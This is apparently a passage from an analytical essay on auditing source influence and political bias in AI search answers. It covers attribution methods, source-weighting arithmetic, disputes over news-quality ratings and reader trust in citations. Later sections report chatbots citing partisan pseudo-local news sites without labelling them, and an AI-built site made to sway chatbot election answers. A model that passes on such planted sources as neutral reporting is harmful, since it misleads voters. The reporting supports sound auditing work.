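The guarantee holds only if the model is "stable", which roughly means that complicated interactions between the sources are weak. Liaw and colleagues tested the method on one prompt, in which Llama-3.2-1B had to find the colour of a heated coating in 12 short passages. Only the seventh passage contained the answer, and removing it had the largest effect, as expected. They calculated that effect exactly and used their method to estimate the other 11. They describe the experiments as "extremely minimal" and point out that removing each of the 12 passages in turn might have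 been faster.

The saving would matter for thousands of words or sentences, but much less for an answer based on ten web pages. The method also estimates the effect of removing one source at a time, so even if it worked perfectly, it would return the same misleading scores for the invented example (0.02, 0.02 and −0.15).

### Comparing influence with citations

Once every page has a score, a researcher can compare the scores with the model's citations. A page may be cited and influential, cited but not influential, influential but not cited, or neither. Suppose the model answers "yes" and cites only page A, and a score above 0.05 or below -0.05 counts as influence.

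| Page | Cited? | Result from removing one page | Result from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Cited without influence | Cited and influential |
| B | No | Neither | Uncited but influential |
| C | No | Uncited but influential | Uncited but influential |

If pages A and B contain the same information, removing only A would leave the answer unchanged because the model could still use B. The citation to A would then look unfaithful even if the model had relied on A. Researchers should therefore check for duplicates before calling a citation unfaithful.

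*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) applied this comparison to the question of whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, read ten documents and cited the two that the benchmark listed as evidence, so an ordinary citation check would have given it a perfect score. According to the removal test, only one of the two cited documents had influence, but so did seven uncited documents.

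This single example is weak evidence of a gap between citation and influence. Faizan and Alharthi had no access to the model's probabilities, so after deleting a document they scored how much a newly written answer differed from the original in wording and citations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.97, so deleting almost any document changed nearly all of the wording and citations. They counted a document as influential if its score was at or above the median, so at least half of the documents had to qualify. If the average covers all ten documents, even the cited document "without influence" must have scored at least 0.65.

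Some of those changes may have had little to do with the deleted document, since small changes to a prompt can alter an answer's wording. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) has a better design for separating influence from this noise. It removes news articles one at a time from the material for 354 forecasting questions and measures the change in the model's stated probability, averaged over three answers. It also reruns the original prompts to measure how much the forecasts vary when nothing is removed. If removing an article moves the forecast by more than five percentage points but leaves the model's written reasoning unchanged, the article has "stealth influence".

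Forecasts are convenient to study because the model states a probability in its answer, and readers can directly interpret a change of five percentage points. An article about the next election may clearly bear on who will win, but its bearing on whether a policy is fair is much harder to express as a number.

### Summaries of opposing views

*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came closest to using these methods on contested questions. (This Yang is not the one who audited news citations.) The researchers gave seven models sets of conflicting passages and asked for balanced summaries. About 1,000 of the sets contained opposing views on political and social questions. The researchers then calculated each passage's Shapley value, set negative values to zero, and turned the rest into shares.

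The balance score is a version of the Gini index, scaled so that it reaches 100 when one passage has all the influence. Three passages with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would score 30. The table shows the results for opposing views, along with faithfulness, which is the percentage of a summary's claims that the passages support.

| Model | Balance score (lower is more even) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
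| GPT-5 | 29.8 | 71.5% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 31.0 | 63.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.0 | 79.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 32.4 | 79.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 34.5 | 92.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.9 | 72.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B wrote the best-supported summaries but used the passages more unevenly than all but one other model, so checking whether each claim is supported wouldn't reveal the imbalance.

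Position explained part of the unevenness. In the summaries by Llama-3.1-8B, the first passage had 35% of the influence, whereas an equal share would have been a little over 20%, since the sets averaged four or five passages. Shuffling the passages didn't remove this advantage, which suggests that it comes from the position rather than from particular passages. Yang and colleagues then adjusted the model's internal activations to counteract this tendency, and its balance score improved from 36.9 to 27.7. In AI search, a similar tendency could give extra weight to whichever page the system places first, and readers couldn't necessarily tell which page that was from the order of the links.

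The scores don't necessarily measure how much each passage influenced the model that wrote the summary. Commercial models such as GPT-5 didn't provide the probabilities needed, so a small separate model, Llama-3.2-1B, calculated how likely each summary was with different sets of passages. The scores therefore measure how well each passage helps Llama predict the summary.

Yang and colleagues checked this on 72 summaries from two open models, using the models' own probabilities. Removing the highest-scoring passage reduced the probability of the summary much more than removing the lowest-scoring one. The scores also agreed with two human judges of balance about as well as the judges agreed with each other, which was only moderately.

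Influence can also be even across passages but uneven across sides. If A, B and C each had a third of the influence, the balance score would be a perfect 0, but two-thirds of the influence would come from passages supporting "yes".

Another way to measure influence is to change what a source argues instead of deleting it. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) gave models material from four sources and varied whether each was positive or negative, independently of the others. A source's share of the influence was the average change in the output when that source switched between positive and negative, divided by the sum of these changes for all four sources. This method keeps every source in place and requires only the model's output. Using it on real articles would mean rewriting them to argue the opposite, which could also change how convincing they are.

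None of these studies compared influence scores with the links in an AI search answer to a contested question. Someone could do this with an open model and a fixed set of pages, by adding up the influence of the pages on each side and comparing each total with the number of links to that side.

### Testing a commercial system from outside

ContextCite requires probabilities, AT2 requires attention weights, and the method of Liaw and colleagues requires tracking how small changes pass through the whole model. If a system returns only text, an outsider has to ask the same question many times and count the answers. A researcher would need roughly 4,100 answers with A and 4,100 without it for the drop from 0.72 to 0.70 to reach two standard errors. The larger effect of removing C would reach that threshold with only about 56 answers with C and 56 without it.

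Zhou and colleagues used a rule that takes much less computation. They ran their quiz questions four times without the user's suggestion. If the model gave the suggested answer at most once, they counted the suggestion as influential, and if it gave that answer three or four times, they counted the suggestion as non-influential. They excluded cases where it gave that answer twice.

This works well for large effects but less well for the invented pages. If the model said "yes" and the researcher removed A, the rule would classify A as non-influential 65% of the time and influential 8% of the time, and would leave it unscored 26% of the time. C would always count as non-influential, because the rule counts a source as influential only if the original answer matches the one the source supports. The rule would therefore miss any page that lowered the model's confidence without changing its answer.

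ContextCite also takes about 32 times as much computation as writing the original answer, although the runs can happen at the same time. This is practical for an auditor with a few hundred questions, but probably not for every answer a company produces.

A page's influence can also depend on which other pages are present, and a single score hides this. Suppose one page reports that exam results rose after a phone ban, and another points out that the study had no comparison group. The criticism may have no effect on its own but a large effect when the study is also present. Its Shapley value would average these cases, but anyone judging whether the model had weighed the evidence properly would want to see them separately.

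What a model learned in training can also hide a page's influence. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 without any pages and 0.96 with all of them, every page may score close to zero, even if the model took them into account. Removing all the pages gives a baseline, which was 0.50 in the invented example. If the baseline is already one-sided, removing pages one by one won't locate the cause of that slant, because it comes from training or from the wording of the question.

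The test also can't measure the influence of a page that the model never received. If a search engine returned only A and B, the probability of "yes" would be 0.87, and removing pages would not reveal that C existed. A researcher would first have to find C, and could then add it and see the probability fall to 0.72. Outsiders may not even know which pages to remove, since, as *Scoring With the Engine* (2026) points out, displayed citations are not a record of what a system retrieved.

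## When unequal weight is bias and when it is sound judgement

If a removal test shows that one page moved a model's answer five times as much as another, that is evidence of bias only if the extra influence was unjustified. Goldman and other defenders of search engines argue that a good system should treat sources unequally. For factual claims, a short calculation shows when sources should get unequal weight and how unequal it should be.

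### How much more weight a better source deserves

A model has to decide whether exam results rise after phone bans, and it starts from even odds. Source A, which is right 90% of the time on such questions, says "yes". Source B, which works independently and is right 60% of the time, says "no".

If the true answer is "yes", A will say so 90% of the time. If it is "no", A will say "yes" only 10% of the time. A's report therefore multiplies the odds of "yes" by 90/10, or 9. B says "no" 40% of the time when the answer is "yes" and 60% when it is "no", so its report multiplies the odds by 40/60:

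odds of "yes" = 1 × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6

The odds are now 6 to 1, a probability of 86%. A model that gave both sources equal weight would call it a tie, and that would be the error. (The calculation assumes that each source is equally accurate whichever answer is true. A source that says "yes" to everything is right whenever the answer is "yes", but its reports are worthless.)

In logarithms, these factors become weights that can be added up. For a source that is right with probability *r*:

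weight = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*))

| How often the source is right | Weight it deserves |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

A deserves 5.4 times the weight of B. But weak sources can outweigh a strong one if there are enough of them and they are independent. Suppose five other websites copy B's report. The copies add no new evidence, but a model that treated all six pages as independent reports would calculate 9 × (2/3)⁶ = 0.79 and rate "no" as slightly more likely than "yes".

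The copies should add nothing because they would repeat B's "no" whether or not B was right. Once B has published, the chance that a copy contains "no" is 100% whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", so each copy multiplies the odds by 1 and they stay at 6.

Real republication can carry some information. Suppose an editor checks reports before reprinting them, and reprints 50% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones. Seeing B's report on that editor's site multiplies the odds against it by 0.4/0.5, which lowers them from 6 to 4.8. An independent source that agreed with B and was just as accurate would have lowered them to 4.

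Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested a weaker version of this standard, which requires only that stronger evidence raise a model's confidence more. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o science questions and evidence for the right answer, either from a reputable source or from an anonymous post or individual. Both models stated more confidence when the source was reputable, as they should, but their accuracy did not always improve.

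Contradictions affected the models less than one might expect. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average confidence was 94.3% with the original evidence and 94.5% after the researchers added negated versions of some sentences. Its accuracy didn't fall either, so it may have identified the false sentences using information from its training.

### Five baselines for one source mix

An auditor with a list of links seldom knows how often each source is right, so usually compares the list with a baseline. Suppose 75% of the pages that a system cites about phone bans favour a ban. As before, the web has 40 pages, 20 on each side. A rating organisation rates 20 of the 40 as high quality, and 15 of those favour a ban while 5 oppose it. These figures and the others in the table are invented.

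| Baseline | Share in favour | Verdict on the system |
|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for each side | 50% | Leans towards a ban by 25 points |
| Ordinary search results | 70% | Leans towards a ban by 5 points |
| Opinion among researchers | 90% | Leans against a ban by 15 points |
| Pages matched for reliability | 75% | No lean |
| Wikipedia's rule of due weight | 65% | Leans towards a ban by 10 points |

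Expecting an equal split assumes that there are two sides and that their cases are equally good. If the auditor treats a full ban, a ban during lessons and no ban as separate positions, each one's equal share drops from a half to a third.

Comparing an AI system with ordinary search shows what the AI added, but it treats the search engine's choices as neutral. Those choices depend heavily on popularity. *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found that half of Google's news results came from 1.9% of the outlets in the United Kingdom and 3% in the United States. These outlets had higher quality scores, but quality had no detectable relationship with an outlet's share of results once the researchers accounted for popularity.

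The choice of baseline can also change the verdict on a real system. Yang describes an experiment by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to a tool that combined GPT-4o with a news database. The tool's sources leaned left, but slightly less than Google's. An auditor who expected an equal split would report a left lean, while one who used Google News as the baseline would report a slight right lean.

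Expert opinion works as a baseline only where there are recognised experts, the question falls within their field and they don't all share a blind spot. Their opinion also has to address the question being asked. Researchers may agree that results rise after bans and still disagree about whether schools should have them.

Matching for reliability means comparing the system's links with available pages of similar quality. This assumes that the quality ratings are sound, and it usually changes the political mix. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) found a correlation of −0.35 between news sites' quality scores and leaning scores, so sites with more right-leaning audiences tended to have lower quality scores. The relationship is weak, since either score accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Still, a system that selected purely on these quality scores would probably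 link to sites further to the left than the average news site.

Wikipedia's rule is that editors should represent views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, not to the number of people who hold them. A view that only a tiny minority holds may get no mention outside an article about it. The rule applies to how much space a view gets, not how many links it gets. If 65% of the discussion in reliable sources favours a ban, an answer with four favourable sentences out of five gives that side 15 percentage points too much space. Following the rule means treating prominence as a fair guide to merit, so a correct finding that few people have noticed yet gets little space.

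### Scores for political leaning

Comparing outlets with a baseline usually requires a leaning score for each one, and the method of scoring brings in assumptions of its own. The scores in Yang's audit come from Yang, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *DomainDemo*, a dataset that the same Yang helped to build. Let *R* be the percentage of the Republicans in their Twitter panel who shared a link to a website, and *D* the percentage of the Democrats who did. Then:

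leaning score = (*R* − *D*) / (*R* + *D*)

If 2% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats shared links to a newspaper, its score is (2 − 3)/(2 + 3) = −0.2. CNN's score of −0.132 means that Republicans shared it at about 77% of the rate Democrats did. Yang's cut-off for a left-leaning outlet, −0.33, means that Democrats were about twice as likely as Republicans to share it.

The score can reflect where an outlet's readers live. Wickedlocal.com, a local news site near Boston, scores −0.387, which is left-leaning by Yang's cut-off, while news9.com in Oklahoma City scores 0.297. Massachusetts votes heavily Democratic and Oklahoma heavily Republican, so both sites might get these scores even if they covered only non-political topics such as traffic and weather.

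Even the zero point is debatable. Democrats in the panel shared links to 74.9 different websites on average, compared with 54.5 for Republicans. A website that received an average share of each party's attention would therefore score about (54.5 − 74.9)/(54.5 + 74.9) = −0.16, slightly to the left of CNN. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula ignores this difference and publish the averages so that others can adjust for it. They also cite earlier research showing that outlets and their audiences usually lean the same way.

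Other scores come from people who judge the content. In its blind surveys, AllSides takes ten headlines and stories from an outlet, removes anything that would identify it and asks participants to place it between left and right. The results run from −9 to +9, and anything within 1 of zero counts as centre. Hiding the name prevents an outlet's reputation from influencing its rating, but ten items are a small sample of its work, and AllSides doesn't always rely on the survey alone. AllSides (2023) notes on its chart that the ratings reflect perspective only, not accuracy or credibility, so an auditor needs a separate measure of quality to judge whether a left-leaning outlet deserved its weight.

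### Do quality ratings have a slant of their own?

*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared ratings of news websites from six groups of experts, including professional fact-checkers and media-rating organisations. The correlations between the groups' ratings ranged from 0.32 to 0.86. Most groups had rated only some of the websites, so Lin and colleagues estimated the missing ratings from the existing ones. They then combined the ratings into a single score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 websites, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination that captures the most variation in the ratings. Reuters scored 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, MSNBC 0.59, Fox News 0.53, Breitbart 0.30 and Natural News 0.

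Yang used these quality scores with a cut-off of 0.5, at which both MSNBC and Fox News count as high quality. Neither does at the 0.6 cut-off that other studies use.

The merged score isn't entirely separate from politics, because it includes some experts' ratings of how unbiased outlets were, along with their ratings of other qualities. An outlet far from the centre, on either side, could therefore score lower for its politics even if its facts were right.

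Most of the public dispute is about NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites from 0 to 100 using nine criteria. According to *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024), a site gets 22 points for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for presenting information responsibly, and 12.5 each for correcting errors and separating news from opinion. None of the nine criteria mentions a political position.

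NewsGuard sells its ratings to AI companies as well as advertisers, which could make an audit circular. If a company trains a model to favour outlets with high NewsGuard scores, and an auditor then checks the model against the same scores, the model will pass even if the scores are slanted. (The merged scores that Lin and colleagues published leave out NewsGuard's ratings, because the company restricts their publication, though including them made little difference.)

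Conservative critics say NewsGuard's ratings are slanted. According to the Washington Examiner's *Media 'watchdog' grades with heavy left-wing bias*, the Media Research Center, a conservative group, found that outlets AllSides places on the left averaged 91 out of 100, while those on the right averaged 66. Sibarium (2026), in *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Program AI Models*, objects that NewsGuard rates *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, as more than twice as reliable as Newsmax, a conservative American network. NewsGuard replies that its criteria don't include viewpoint and that several right-leaning outlets score higher than comparable left-leaning ones. Fox News, for example, is rated above MSNBC, and the Daily Caller above the Daily Kos.

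A gap of 25 points would be unfair if the two groups were equally reliable, but correct if their reliability differed by that much. Neither the averages nor the favourable pairs can show which is the case.

*Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies* (Mosleh, 2024) describes the same problem with suspensions on Twitter. Twitter later suspended 19.6% of sampled users who had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election, but only 4.5% of those who had shared a pro-Biden one. The Trump group had also shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. That ratio held whether the quality ratings came from eight professional fact-checkers or from politically balanced groups of ordinary people, so the fact-checkers' politics can't easily explain it.

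This is good evidence of a real difference, but it doesn't show that raters rank every outlet fairly. The 60 sites in the study included 20 that published fake news, and those sites are much easier to tell from mainstream newspapers than Fox News is from MSNBC. *Reliability Criteria for News Websites* (2024) also found that both users and experts often consider a site's political alignment when they judge its reliability. A politically balanced group of raters cancels this out only if both sides do it to the same extent.

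Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, used Community Notes instead of expert raters. In this system, users of X write corrections to posts, and X shows a correction only if users who usually disagree both find it helpful. Between January 2023 and June 2024, X showed corrections on 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats. This is evidence about users' posts, not about newspapers, which can be accurate even if their readers are careless about what they post.

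Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* (2025) reports that researchers thought it unlikely that NewsGuard was biased against conservative outlets. They attributed the low scores to a large number of right-wing American sites that ignore professional standards. In the same article, Jana Lasser, a co-author of the study, points out that NewsGuard's ratings agree with those of other fact-checkers. The comparison of six rating sets, which Lasser also worked on, warns that merging ratings can't remove a bias that all the raters share.

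Complaints from both sides don't prove neutrality either. Ad Fontes Media's *The Left and Right Agree We're Biased* responds to criticism from The Young Turks, a left-wing programme, and the Media Research Center, a right-wing group. But a rater with moderately left-wing views would also draw complaints from both the right and people further to the left.

The dispute has reached the courts. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded NewsGuard's records in May 2025, and the company sued in February 2026, accusing the agency of retaliating against its journalism. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that the agency dropped the demand in April, that a judge refused NewsGuard an injunction, and that the company appealed. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*, the appeal judges asked NewsGuard's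 lawyer how the agency had harmed the company.

A ruling is unlikely to show whether NewsGuard's ratings are fair. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A media-rating company says a Trump agency is threatening its livelihood* (2026), co-founder Steven Brill said, "We have a constitutional right to be biased", but insisted that the company was apolitical.

The evidence is fairly strong that sites at the bottom of the quality scale deserve their low scores, because people with different politics judge them similarly. The evidence is much weaker for well-known partisan outlets in the middle, where a small slant in the ratings could reverse their order.

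### Three tests that need no neutral baseline

An auditor can look for bias without first deciding what the ideal mix of sources would be.

One test is whether the model weights sources according to their measured reliability. This requires sources with a track record, such as polling firms or outlets whose past claims have been checked. The researcher attributes the same claim to each source, measures how much each name shifts the model's log-odds that the claim is true, and compares those shifts with the weights that the sources' accuracy justifies. Suppose a model gives weights of 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 to sources that are right 60%, 75% and 90% of the time. It ranks them correctly, but it gives the least reliable source more than twice the weight it deserves and the most reliable only about 60% of what it deserves.

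The record has to come from the same subject, since a newspaper that is usually right about elections may be poor on medicine. It also has to be long. If a source was right on 18 of 20 checked claims, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 70% to 97%, so the right weight for it could be anywhere from about 0.85 to 3.5.

**Does the model treat equally reliable outlets on opposite sides alike?** A source swap can test this with pairs of outlets that have similar quality scores, such as Common Dreams, a left-wing site, and Fox News. Here are their scores from Lin and colleagues:

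| | Merged score | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Dreams | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Fox News | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |

Common Dreams and Fox News have almost identical merged scores, but the raters disagree widely about Common Dreams. An auditor should therefore ask how wrong the ratings would have to be to justify a gap in how often a model chooses each outlet. Suppose a model chooses the Common Dreams version of an article 60% of the time and the Fox News version 40%, and that across all outlets a difference of 0.1 in quality corresponds to a gap of 5 percentage points. By Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings, Common Dreams is 0.17 ahead, which would justify 8.5 of the 20 points. By the fact-checkers' ratings, it is far behind, so the model should have preferred Fox News.

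A convincing test of bias would need dozens of pairs of sources rather than one, matched for fame as well as quality, since a model may simply give more weight to names that appear more often in its training data. If the gap in weight favoured the same side under every set of quality ratings, including one made by critics of the other sets, it would be hard to defend as sound judgement.

An outlet founded in 1956 is 70 years old in 2026, so a model should respond to both descriptions in the same way. Khan and colleagues replaced outlets' names with credentials like these and found that models often judged a source's prestige differently depending on whether they saw its age or its founding year. GPT-4.1 Mini was also inconsistent about follower counts. It favoured sources with fewer followers when asked directly, but those with more when choosing between articles. However, the models always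 preferred a higher h5-index, which measures how often other researchers cite a journal's recent papers.

This test needs no ratings, and failing it is a fault whatever one thinks of the outlets. The researcher should state the current date in the prompt, because a model that uses 2024 as the current year will get the outlet's age wrong. A model could pass and still be unfair if it consistently favoured one side's outlets, however they were described.

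### Where reliability settles less

The calculation with sources A and B depends on how often each is right. That makes sense for the question of whether exam results rise after phone bans. But whether schools should ban phones also depends on how much a pupil's freedom matters compared with better results, and nobody has a record of being right 90% of the time about how to weigh the two.

Suppose two parents accept the 86% probability that a ban would raise results, and both think pupils would definitely lose some freedom. The first parent considers that loss half as important as the gain in results, and the second considers it 95% as important. The expected gain is 86% of the full gain, so the first should support a ban and the second should oppose it. Evidence that raised the probability above 95% could change the second parent's mind, but no increase in the probability would change the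 mind of a third parent who thought the loss more important than the gain.

Reliability still matters in such disputes, because a source can misreport what teachers think or base a moral argument on a false statistic. But a good record on exam results gives a source no special authority on how much freedom is worth. An answer could properly give A most of the weight on exam results and then set out several positions on freedom, including the pupils' own.

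Quality scores can do harm if a system applies them to both the factual and the moral parts of the question. An outlet that scores low for careless news reporting may still publish the clearest statement of a moral view that many people hold. Excluding it may be reasonable when the model is collecting evidence about exam results, but when the model is describing what people value, the same filter could leave out a whole side. Because low scores are more common among outlets on the right, the filter would probably leave out conservative positions more often.

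## Do citations help readers notice bias?

Unlike an auditor, who can compare thousands of links with several baselines, a reader has one answer and a few links. Those links help the reader check the answer only if the reader follows them.

Few readers open the cited sources to check for bias. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that a panel of Google users clicked a cited source on only 1% of visits to pages with an AI Overview. The study counted only the first three links in each Overview, so the true figure is probably a little higher. Users also clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of that gap may be due to differences in what people searched for.

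Chatbot users seem to check more often, at least when they know they are in a study. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had the highest rates of any system tested, at about 22% for hovering over references and 12% for clicking on them. User satisfaction stayed high even with Qwen, whose references were less accurate.

Readers who open a link will usually miss a faulty citation. Suppose each answer cites five pages, one of which doesn't support its sentence, and readers open one link at random in 12% of answers. They will open the faulty one in only 2.4% of answers. Bias is even harder to catch, because no single page reveals it.

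### What links do to trust

Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested whether links make people trust an answer more (*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, AAAI 2025). In March 2024, 303 people each typed ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT-4 answered in up to three sentences. The researchers randomly assigned each person to see no links, one link or five. They found the links by searching Google for the finished answer, so these were generate-then-retrieve citations. Some participants instead saw random links taken from other people's questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about slow cookers.

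People rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers with links scored higher than answers without, but answers with five links scored no higher than answers with one. Random links scored lower than relevant ones, so participants noticed relevance at least to some extent. The statistical test for the number of links treated about 3,040 ratings as independent although each person gave ten, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

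The links appeared only as numbers, and participants had to hover over a number to see the web address. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with links, or about 10%. When they checked random links, their average trust was 7.55, which was not statistically different from the 7.73 for answers without links. A glance at an irrelevant address may have been enough to cancel the benefit of having a citation. The study recorded hovering but not reading, so it doesn't show what people conclude from the source itself.

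Answers that people checked got lower ratings overall. Checking may have reduced their trust, or people may have checked the answers they already doubted. The second explanation fits better with Ding and colleagues' theory, which treats checking as a sign of distrust. If that explanation is right, citations are least likely to expose a bias that the reader shares. Participants also trusted answers to political questions more than other answers. Ding and colleagues attribute this to people wording political questions to fit what they already believe. They based that explanation on reading the questions and answers, and didn't test it.

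Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, used questions that are closer to the subject here, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. They showed 4,927 American adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine questions, with or without its references. For seven of the questions, they also made a version in which one reference was broken, invalid or invented. (The original references for the other two already included invented ones.)

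On average, references raised trust about as much when one was bad as when all were good. This is compatible with Ding's result, since one bad reference among several is much harder to spot than a full set of random ones. References also made people click more and spend longer on the answer, so they encourage some checking.

The effect varied by subject. References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs lost to AI. They had no significant effect on trust in answers about gun control, immigration, tax, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may have firmer views on some of these six subjects, so that links do little to persuade them. But an estimate for one question is less precise than an average over nine, so small effects could have gone undetected.

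Li and Aral's trust score is also an imperfect guide to whether people noticed bias. It averages ratings of how accurate, believable, complete, trustworthy and unbiased an answer seemed. The "unbiased" rating was only loosely tied to the trust that all five ratings have in common, with a factor loading between 0.42 and 0.56, compared with 0.68 to 0.95 for the others. A reader can think an answer is accurate but slanted, so a higher average doesn't necessarily mean that people found the answer fairer.

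### Votes for irrelevant links

Search Arena, the website that supplied Yang's data, shows what people prefer when they ask questions of their own. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, analysed 12,652 votes between pairs of answers from spring 2025. Their model of the votes works roughly like this:

log-odds of preferring answer A = difference in the two systems' strength + *b* × difference in some feature

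Answers with more citations tended to win (*b* = 0.21). In about 800 conversations, Miroyan and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each cited page supported its claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Supporting citations had a *b* of 0.29, and irrelevant ones had a *b* of 0.27. If two answers are otherwise equal, one more unit of supporting citations, on the study's normalised scale, raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 57.2%, and one more unit of irrelevant citations raises it to 56.7%.

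The voters may not have opened the links. Many of the irrelevant pages were on related subjects, or came close to supporting the claim, so their titles would have done little to show that they were irrelevant. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect on votes. Yang found in the same data that votes weren't related to the political leaning or quality of the news outlets cited.

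These are correlations, and a system that cites more pages may also have searched more thoroughly and written a better answer. That could explain why extra links helped in Search Arena but not in Ding's experiment, where only the links varied. Search Arena users also saw two answers side by side, which makes a difference in the number of links easier to notice.

### Three forms of citation-washing

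Citation-washing gives a claim authority through citations that don't support it or that hide how biased its sources are. The term describes an effect on the reader, whether or not anyone intends it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Form | Example | What a reader must do to notice |
|---|---|---|
| A real page that doesn't support the claim | "Phone bans reduce bullying" links to a price list for phone pouches. | Read the cited page |
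| A long list of links that the text never uses | An answer based on two pages ends with a list of 20. | Match each link to a sentence |
| A partisan or machine-written page presented as ordinary reporting | A "local newspaper" run by a phone industry group reports that parents oppose a ban. | Find out who publishes the site, and how |

Search Arena's irrelevant citations belong in the top row. Forum AI, which tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions, reported a similar problem in May 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI as saying that answers with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to contain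 buried errors. This may be partly because longer answers have room for more links and more mistakes.

Unused links, which Venkit and colleagues counted in DeepTRACE, are a weaker form of washing. Ding's results suggest that padding a list from one link to five increases readers' trust only a little, but a long list slows checking because the reader has to work out which pages matter.

A partisan page that looks like ordinary news is the hardest for readers to recognize as biased, because the citation may be entirely correct. The page exists and supports the sentence, and the model may actually have used it.

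### Partisan sites that look like local news

Before the American elections of November 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked seven chatbots election questions involving twelve partisan sites that resemble local newspapers, six on the left and six on the right. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

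The rates ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT, with Claude at 50%. These percentages fit 24 answers per chatbot, which would mean 7 answers for Grok, 17 for ChatGPT and 12 for Claude, so repeating the test could easily change the order. Because the questions involved those particular sites, the test can't show how often such sites appear in answers to ordinary election questions.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more articles during the period. The gap might be much smaller, or disappear, if it were adjusted for the number of articles available.

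A reader who saw only the names *The Alaska Independent*, *The Alaska Navigator* and *Juneau Independent* could hardly have guessed which was the local newsroom. American Independent Media runs the first, and One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, is behind the second. The *Juneau Independent*, which reported this, is a local outlet with no connection to *The Alaska Independent*.

NewsGuard has a commercial interest in these findings because it sells a browser extension, for $4.95 a month, that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its analysts wrote up the audit for *Politico*, which didn't repeat the test.

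NPR, the American public radio network, found much the same thing in October with a different set of sites. According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), NPR asked ChatGPT about competitive races for the House of Representatives, and 19 of the answers, about half, cited a network of sites that look like local news and promote Democratic candidates. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified 37 sites in the network. Ten of them each promote a different Democrat in a competitive House race, and each of those candidates has a second site that publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for them.

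Among other questions, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district care about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, praised the detail of his published plan and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. According to its own description, the site reports on Kalamazoo and southwest Michigan, but NPR found that all 16 of its published stories were about McCann.

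A voter who opened that link would have found a page that looked like news and may well have supported the sentence. To notice the bias, the voter would have had to look through the rest of the site and see that every story was about the same man. Looking up the owner wouldn't have helped, since NPR couldn't find out who runs the sites. The question may also have favoured the *Beacon*, because few genuine newspapers are likely to publish a string of articles on one candidate's plans for affordability.

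The problem extends beyond one party. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the *Washington Post*'s tests of the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its election answers, and Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups, but it was often linking to the Ballot Brief by the second round.

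Going back to an ordinary search engine might not help. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test NPR ran with NewsGuard in August, comparing how chatbots and search engines handled false stories. The chatbots failed less often, and they cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search engines linked to them. The comparison is loose because a chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story or didn't challenge a false premise, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page were false.

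### Pages that a machine wrote

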